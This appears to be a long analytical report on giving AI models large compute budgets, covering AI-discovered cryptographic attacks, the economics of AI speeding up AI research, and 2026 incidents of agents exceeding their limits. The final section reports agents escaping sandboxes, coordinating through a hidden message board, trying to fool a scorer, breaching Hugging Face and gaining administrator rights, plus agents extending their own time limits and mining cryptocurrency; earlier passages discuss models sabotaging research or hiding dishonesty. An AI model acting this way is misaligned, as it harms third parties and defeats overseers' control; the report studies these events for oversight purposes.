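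The attack is still far from practical. The attacker would first have to get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks of data, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion blocks a second. Green adds that the attack needs 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, and that the speedup was calculated on paper and might not hold if someone worked out every detail. He calls it a small but interesting increment in knowledge.

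At first the model did not seriously attempt the problem, and its early runs ended with messages that described AES as too well studied for it to find anything easy. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its working instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days it produced several hundred million tokens and received only three substantive messages, which told it to keep to the target and look for something worth publishing. It found the fingerprint after several days and had refined the attack by the time it had produced a billion tokens.

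Anthropic also lists results on two other weakened ciphers:

| Target | Earlier best attack | Mythos Preview's attack | Practical to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (test size) | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations | Yes |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2013 attack | 200 to 800 times faster | No |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of plaintexts, 2⁸⁶ work | under 2³⁰ plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop computer | Yes |
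| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | over 2⁷⁰ pairs of plaintexts, 2⁹⁰ decryptions | full key recovery | Yes |

Anthropic had not finished studying the LEA attack and planned to publish the details later. None of the four affects a system in use.

### What $100,000 of compute bought

The AES attack also cost about $100,000. If a laboratory tested its model with $10 per task and then gave it ten thousand times as much, the model would have $100,000 for each task. The two cases are therefore examples of what a model can do with roughly that budget.

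Anthropic gives the cost and duration of the work but not the number or type of processors. Most of the effort it describes went into the model's reasoning, and the finished attacks that can be run in practice need little hardware. The HAWK demonstration used one server, and the LEA attack runs on a desktop computer. A rule that denied the model a supercomputer but did not limit its token use might well have allowed both discoveries, but a cap of a few dollars per task would very probably have prevented them.

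The AES case is weaker evidence about compute than its cost suggests. Anthropic does not report what the model achieved with $1,000 or $10,000, and the researcher changed the instructions during the work. The early runs failed because of poor elicitation, and a larger budget might only have produced more claims that the task was hopeless. Testers who record such a failure should check whether the model actually attempted the task.

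It is also unclear how often this much spending leads to a success. Besides the attacks in the table, Anthropic mentions gains of less than tenfold on three other algorithms, but it doesn't say on how many targets the model found nothing. If it had paid for 20 projects of this size and two had succeeded, the cost per success would have been $1 million. Epoch AI's test on Erdős conjectures is more useful here because Epoch AI reported 66 failures along with GPT-6 Astra's two successes.

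Checking the AES attack took far longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green sees verification as the new bottleneck because models are better at producing plausible results than correct ones. A laboratory that ran ten such projects at once could finish them in a week, but the same two people would then need ten months to check them. If people must review the model's output from each stage of access before allowing the next, their time may limit progress more than compute does.

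### A quantum attack found without a quantum computer

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results from unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM, which sets up shared secret keys, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. NIST issued both encryption standards in 2024 to withstand quantum computers. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM and that the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it in their designs.

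Both standards use structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns allow smaller keys and faster calculations but may also help an attacker. The lattices have a degree n, which is the size of each structured component, and a rank k, which is the number of components. For a fixed rank, the new algorithm's running time grows roughly as n raised to the power log n. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise that expression from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, a factor of about 130,000. If the running time grew as 2ⁿ, the same doubling would multiply it by 2²⁵⁶. Cryptographers call the slower growth quasi-polynomial and had not expected a quantum attack on these problems to achieve it.

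The advantage is asymptotic, so it appears only for very large n. The rank k is also in the exponent, so the attack needs far more computation as k rises. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 researchers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* in 2026, two weeks after Anthropic had shared the papers with several of the panel's members. CIRG found that, against the actual standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far beyond practical reach. Breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. A machine that had performed a billion billion operations every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2¹¹⁸.

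CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and combining them with schemes based on different mathematics. According to The Block, Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest algorithms of their kind, but the result has lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

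The quantum theorist Scott Aaronson was more alarmed at first. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written before the papers appeared, he assumed that the claim was correct and concluded that the underlying problems no longer counted as hard for quantum computers. He saw no imminent danger because the algorithm's constants were very large, but he noted that later work often reduces such constants. Tsai (2026) records in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* that Aaronson added after publication that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could improve the attack's dependence on rank.

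The models designed a quantum attack that no existing machine could run, working out the mathematics on ordinary computers. Withholding a quantum processor from a model therefore prevents it from running such an attack, but not from finding one. Once the method is public, anyone who later builds a large enough machine can use it, whatever the laboratory allows its own model to do.

Nobody can check the result by running it. Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, says in the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist. Anthropic published the main claims in Lean 4, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, but Green warns that a machine-checked proof still depends on stating the theorem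 correctly, which often requires a human expert.

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) also argues that Lean code is a useful signal of correctness, but that people need to run further tests when an AI system has written it. Nobody had yet done this systematically for the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

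Anthropic did report its models' failures this time. The models found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices are secure. It asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. With that information, outsiders could begin to estimate how success depends on compute.

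### How many qubits an attack needs

Older encryption is much more vulnerable to quantum computers, because Shor's algorithm breaks it in theory. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number, which would break the widely used RSA-2048, would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. He assumed the same hardware error rate as in 2019, so the new method needed fewer qubits because of better algorithms and error correction.

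Elliptic-curve encryption uses shorter keys, so breaking it takes a smaller quantum computer. In March 2026, a Google team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. The same month, researchers at Caltech and the start-up Oratomic proposed a much slower design that might need only about 10,000 atoms. By comparison, Quantinuum's Helios quantum computer has 98 physical qubits.

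These estimates fell because people found better methods, and a model can look for such methods without a quantum computer. If it reduced the requirement for breaking RSA another tenfold, every future owner of a quantum computer would benefit, including those the laboratory would least like to help. Restricting only the model's hardware would not prevent this. The laboratory would have to limit how much inference the model uses to design quantum attacks, or control who sees the results.

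### The NSA's warning of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, told the networks' operators to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US officials said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies said in a joint statement that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

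A US official said that the warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's four papers, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official declined to name the companies involved. Anthropic's main result would need an enormous quantum computer and concerns the newer standards that the government wants organisations to move to. The undisclosed discovery concerns systems in use today, and the government has not said publicly what the weakness is or whether exploiting it would require a quantum computer.

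Some people with more information than the public take the warning seriously. In an Associated Press report on WPXI, Matthew Prince, who heads the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, says he was briefed on something and calls it "a big deal". But outsiders do not know which model made the discovery, how much compute it used or how much human help it had. The warning is a reason to upgrade encryption, but it is very little evidence of how dangerous it is to give a model more compute.

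### AI systems on scientific machines

Many of AI's clearest scientific successes so far have been in mathematics, partly because a model can do much of the work by reasoning alone. Anthropic mentions several open Erdős problems that Google researchers resolved with Gemini, and the Jacobian conjecture, which its own Claude Fable 5 resolved. Green notes that the Jacobian result is a simple counterexample that people can check by calculation. Physics and chemistry depend more on simulations and experiments, so the scientific case for giving models access to large computers is stronger in those fields.

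The US government has decided to give AI systems such access. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and federal scientific data with AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order sets out a plan based on what the government expects from AI systems, so it is not evidence of what they can do.

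Earlier, in January 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and also does civilian research, announced that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would run on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Researchers there and at two other national laboratories would use it. OpenAI said that staff with security clearances would advise on safety and that it would selectively review uses in nuclear security. A model running on a supercomputer still needs separate permission to submit its own simulations. Los Alamos researchers have built a different system, URSA, whose agents can submit simulations using physics codes.

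Researchers from Oxford, Toronto and elsewhere reported in 2024 that language-model agents had also planned and run experiments on a superconducting quantum processor for hours. The agents produced and measured entangled states, in which the results for different qubits are linked, about as well as human scientists. They worked from the laboratory's library of procedures, which limited what they could do to the machine. The benefit was that the agents took over slow, repetitive laboratory work. They gained no useful computing power from the processor, so the experiment provides little evidence about the danger of giving a model a quantum speedup.

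These cases support access for particular jobs. A model that calibrates a processor needs a list of permitted operations, and one that designs fusion targets needs a quota of simulation runs, but neither needs unrestricted use of a cluster.

### Finding weaknesses before attackers do

Finding weaknesses is most valuable before a system is in wide use. HAWK's designers could withdraw it without asking anyone to change software, but a practical attack on ML-KEM would force changes to browsers, web servers and messaging services. Ryan warns that rushed changes to keys or ciphers can cause security failures. Green thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world is still choosing its post-quantum algorithms. He sees the most room for progress in public-key encryption, where too few people have studied the underlying problems to rule out better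 attacks.

Delay also does harm because attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting them. If a laboratory waited a year before letting its model look for a weakness in the encryption, people would send another year of messages that someone could eventually read.

The argument against access is that an attack is dangerous until defenders have repaired the system. Anthropic asks how researchers should respond if a model finds a flaw with immediate real-world consequences, and has no complete answer. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves could steal the methods that AI companies discover. A sandbox can stop a model from using an attack against outside computers, but it does not remove this risk, because the people running the sandbox read the results and can pass them on or lose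 them.

Keeping a result secret has also proved difficult. Before the lattice papers appeared, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title, a code meant to hide the title but let him prove later that he had known it. Another user recovered the title by having AI models generate plausible guesses until one matched the hash. Meanwhile, people speculated that AI had broken the encryption used by banks and cryptocurrencies. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had let the fear spread and left outsiders to reassure people.

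A laboratory could reduce these risks by letting its model use large amounts of computing power on proposed schemes and weakened ciphers, but requiring a disclosure plan before allowing the same amount for encryption in use. The boundary between the two is not always clear. Anthropic's models were working on abstract lattice problems in November, but the main result concerned standards that millions of people already rely on.

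## Whether large compute would let AI systems speed up AI research

If a model finds a better way to train AI systems, rather than a flaw in a cipher, the laboratory may use its discovery to build the next model. This has already happened on a small scale. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. A more capable agent with a supercomputer could try thousands of such ideas and then train its own successor. The laboratory would then have a new system that its tests had not covered, although it had approved compute only for the original one.

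The model could also harm its successor by doing the research dishonestly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model could alter figures, hide inconvenient results or lead researchers to pursue false leads. Such small actions are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer to a research question beforehand.

The laboratory can test the successor too, but only if it has time. If a full round of tests takes three months, testers can easily keep up with one new model a year. But if a new model arrives every six weeks, two newer models will exist by the time they report.

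### The feedback loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the process as a loop:

1. Researchers and AI systems run experiments and find better training methods.
2. These methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that a model of a given ability takes less compute to train.
3. With the same training compute as before, the company can now train a more capable model.
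4. That model contributes more to the research, and the loop starts again.

Using AI systems to improve AI does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, because good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year while research effort has also roughly tripled. To keep the same pace, researchers have therefore had to double their effort each time efficiency doubled. Each doubling of efficiency would have to produce AI systems that more than double research effort for there to be a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning one that continues without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

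Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as r × a × c > 1. Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The term r is the long-run gain in algorithmic efficiency from more research effort, which they put at about 1. The term a is the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and c is the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On that scale c is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

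One estimate puts the actual productivity gain at about 9% for each point of model improvement. It starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and spreads that gain over the 16 points by which the company's models had improved since February 2025. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so progress would slow unless the company kept adding people or machines.

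Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of a 1.55-times speed-up, which would mean less than 3% per point. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from occasional help to routine use. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

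The acceleration might also be narrow or brief. AI systems may improve quickly at tasks with fast, clear feedback, such as making a program run faster, and slowly at work whose success is hard to measure. Some of the tasks with fast feedback also leave little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples first. One METR experiment is consistent with this comparison. The Decoder reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimised heavily. The agents made only small contributions. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work, so people might have gained 4%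 for $10,000.

### Whether research labour can replace experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no more machines, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

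Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough compute for ten experiments a week, and then adds AI researchers until it has 1,000. At one extreme, every experiment needs both a researcher and a share of the compute, so the laboratory still completes ten a week. The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is then zero, and the two are perfect complements. At the other extreme, a researcher learns as much from a week of careful thought as from an experiment. The laboratory's output rises from the equivalent of 20 experiments a week to 1,010, about 50 times as many. The elasticity is then infinite, and the two are perfect substitutes.

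A standard formula covers the cases in between. If K is compute, L is research labour and both have equal weight, the pace of progress is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when research labour grows and compute stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
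|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 8 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| Infinite | 50 | 5,000 | no ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits progress regardless of how many AI researchers there are or how capable they are. Small differences in this elasticity have little effect at first but a large effect later.

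Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour. Using this reasoning, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

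Whitfill and Wu then accounted for growth in model size. An experiment on a system near the size of the largest models takes much more compute than it did in 2014, so a company can own far more compute without being able to run more such experiments. When they counted these experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

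The same 27 observations therefore support nearly opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but any change over the decade could distort both results.

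Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that compute is a weaker bottleneck than economists' figures suggest. Estimates from the wider economy, mostly of how far labour can replace machinery, run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its present pace. The note objects that the studies behind these estimates usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it many thousandfold. It also objects that they measure the effect of a factory hiring more workers, not of its workers becoming smarter or thinking faster.

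Forethought adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same machines can run more of them. Over the past ten years, the largest models grew faster than the supply of compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near their size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reason to doubt Whitfill and Wu's second result, and it counts against the objection that only experiments near that size matter.

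Forethought puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will increase effective training compute (compute times algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year, which is about four and a half years of progress at recent rates. In a separate paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These estimates are judgements that assume AI has already automated the research.

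All the ceilings in the table assume that labour and compute matter equally today. At an elasticity of 0.71, the ceiling falls from 6 to just under 3 if compute has two thirds of the weight, and rises to 32 if it has one quarter. A laboratory with more machines than its staff can use well would gain more from AI researchers than one whose staff already wait for computing time.

People can be a bottleneck as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit on research capacity when AI can do a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest. With L human researchers and unlimited compute, capacity cannot exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. If σ is 0.5, automating half the tasks multiplies capacity by at most 4, automating 90% by at most 100, and automating 99% by at most 10,000. A supercomputer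 would therefore add much more once AI had automated almost all research tasks than it would today. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

### What a limit on compute would achieve

If experiments are the bottleneck, withholding compute is an effective way to slow AI research. If a laboratory already has 100 times its original research labour and its compute for experiments is halved, its pace of research also halves when the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is zero. The pace falls by 40% at an elasticity of 0.83, by 29% at 1, and by only about half of 1% if the two are perfect substitutes.

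Limiting inference compute would slow research even if thinking could fully replace experiments, because AI systems doing research need compute to run. A model restricted to 125 copies would do far less research than one running 12,500. A laboratory that is unsure how well thinking can replace experiments should therefore limit both the jobs a model can submit and the number of copies it can run.

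Both limits weaken as software improves. In Whitfill and Wu's model, more efficient algorithms let the same inference compute run more copies. If efficiency triples in a year and the gain carries over fully to inference, the laboratory must cut the compute allowance to a third to keep the number of copies constant.

A limit on the compute used to train the next model may constrain progress more effectively. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models, at about 2.5 times a year, than for small ones, at about 1.5 times. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With compute fixed at 10 units, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing. However, researchers may have found methods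 that suit large models because they had ever larger clusters. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that suit small models.

A laboratory could learn more about its own bottleneck without waiting for better economic data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The laboratory could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams extra AI labour, extra compute or neither, and comparing their progress. Such a trial would be reasonable at an early stage of access, when the amounts are small.

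### The companies' own figures

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure. Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 ("leads"), AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

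Anthropic based the measurement on internal records such as Slack messages. The figure describes how people and AI divide the work, so it does not show a 26% increase in speed. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and gain little if those tasks were easy or if people spent the time saved checking the AI's work.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.05% to 5% or from 0.5% to 50%. Willison (2026) describes a chart in OpenAI's September report in which daily spending on coding agents for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Both figures measure how much AI the company uses, not how much faster the research went.

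Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR recommended larger samples and more precise answer options, and said that the report did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

The best evidence so far is METR's more recent review of Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access from August to October to data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.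 If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Anthropic had previously reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the document accompanying Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. This is some evidence that compute is not yet a tight bottleneck, but the pace could double even at an elasticity of 0.5. If the pace rises to five or ten times while compute grows no faster than before, the lowest estimates of elasticity will be hard to defend. The review also does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period. People working with AI assistance still did most of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little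 confidence in that conclusion.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this criticism in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He adds that Anthropic will soon publish its own analysis. METR's review is more independent than a company's own announcement, but it relies on data Anthropic supplied. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated their own speed-up at up to 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

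### Compute for safety research

AI systems can also use a cluster to work on safety. They could search for ways to make a model misbehave, test methods for detecting deception, or study how a model's behaviour changes as its compute grows. If this work, like other AI research, is limited by how many experiments can be run, withholding compute slows it too. A laboratory that gives its models little compute for a year may gain time for testing without developing better tests.

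How much this matters depends on what the models would do with the extra compute. Anthropic reported that safety work received about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development during one week in July 2026. According to Mint, safety's share of the AI-driven part was about 12%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same compute as going to safety monitoring, so it is unclear how much of it went to new research. If a laboratory with a 12% share doubled its compute for AI-driven research and kept the same division, other work would receive about seven times as much of the increase as safety. A laboratory that granted the extra compute for the sake of safety would have to reserve it for safety projects.

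Safety research may also benefit less from automation. It is easy to measure whether a training method is 5% faster, but much harder to check whether a method makes models honest, because a model that has learned to hide its dishonesty may pass the same tests as an honest one. If the model doing the research has the flaw that the research is meant to find, it could also steer the work away from that flaw.

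People would need to check the results, and they already read very little of what AI agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that one automated system monitors every action before it takes effect, while another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which only about 50 reach a person.

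Some safety projects avoid part of this problem because researchers know the answer in advance. For example, they can plant a hidden flaw in a small model and give AI agents a large amount of compute to find it. The laboratory can score the agents on whether they succeed and keep the results from the team that trains its next model. It could grant large amounts of compute for such projects earlier than for open-ended work on new training methods.

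## Incidents in which AI agents went beyond their limits

A laboratory that gives a model compute for testing or safety research relies on the sandbox and the compute budget to limit what the model can do. In 2026 several organisations reported agents that had exceeded such limits. Most of them broke rules about where they could go, but a few cases involved how much computing power they could use.

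### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident is the attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that block hacking requests in its products and gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

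OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Each had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but they all obtained software from the same internal service. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Stuck agents looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in the shared service. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

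The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. They looked for a way to fool the scorer, guessed that Hugging Face might hold clues, and about 700 of them joined in attacking the company. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*.

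| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took control of the shared service, which their activity eventually crashed | An alert on 27 June led staff to investigate, but they let the test continue |
| 5 to 7 July | | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing |
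| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| 11 to 13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator rights inside OpenAI | An alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack the next day |

Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. By then, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One warning was the crash on 4 July, which the agents caused by heavy use of the shared service. A laboratory that measures each agent's usage and investigates unusual amounts might notice such activity before anything crashes.

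### Whether the agents gained more computing power

dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the agents' activity also extended to an OpenAI research cluster. This matters for the laboratory's decision because agents that control a cluster might be able to raise their own compute limit.

OpenAI confirms that on 19 July agents gained administrator rights over a cluster in its research environment, as well as credentials for other internal services. Anyone with such rights can normally start and stop programs across the cluster. The next day, staff shut down six groups of programs that models had started. But OpenAI describes no attempt to run more copies of a model or to use the cluster for extra reasoning, and it says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR investigated events only up to 13 July, so it cannot confirm this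 account.

The agents did use computers outside OpenAI. Modal rents out cloud computers, and one of its customers had left a service open to anyone on the internet, according to a statement by Modal's technology chief that Willison reproduces. The agents used that service as a base for the attack. The programs they ran there and on Hugging Face's servers relayed requests and collected data, which takes little computing power.

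*On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that the models' weights never left OpenAI's own machines, where they kept running. OpenAI could therefore still stop every agent by shutting down those machines, and any limit it placed on inference would still have applied. It would have lost both kinds of control if the agents had copied the weights to a large enough computer elsewhere.

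Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept restarting the system, and the number of running programs grew until a person intervened. A laboratory can prevent the first problem by enforcing the limit from outside the sandbox, where the model cannot edit it.

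*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a more serious case. During training, an agent diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency without being asked. The team found out because a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from its training servers. This is the most direct example of an agent misusing compute, but the account is short and omits how much computing power the agent took.

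### How the size of the budget affected behaviour

OpenAI found that agents with larger token allowances were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. Task difficulty also mattered. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI set the allowances, so difficulty alone cannot explain their effect if agents with large and small allowances had a similar mix of tasks.

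A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to break a rule, just as running more copies does. The chance of breaking one per token may also rise during a run, because an agent tries ordinary methods first and turns to forbidden ones when they fail. OpenAI reports that its agents often followed this pattern.

The earlier calculation for 12,500 copies assumed that harmful events were independent, but the agents in July influenced one another. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. They identified it as outside their task but took part to help the group. When copies can communicate, harm can therefore grow faster than the number of copies, which a test of one copy cannot reveal.

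Some agents looked for others with little of their token budget left, because these had less to lose, and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. METR recommends telling agents their budget so that they can plan, but this may be risky when agents can exchange messages.

The incident fits the argument that a capable system will seek resources as a means to almost any goal. The agents sought internet access, passwords and administrator rights because these could help them get a passing score. But there is little sign that they wanted computing power. They mainly lacked information about the scorer, which a faster machine would not have provided.

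### Other incidents in 2026

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. The chatbot ran on computers outside the run, so the agent obtained a small amount of inference that its token budget did not cover.

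Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* compares the July attack with an earlier one at Anthropic. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that two Claude models and an internal model broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The incidents went back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose them until the end of July. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

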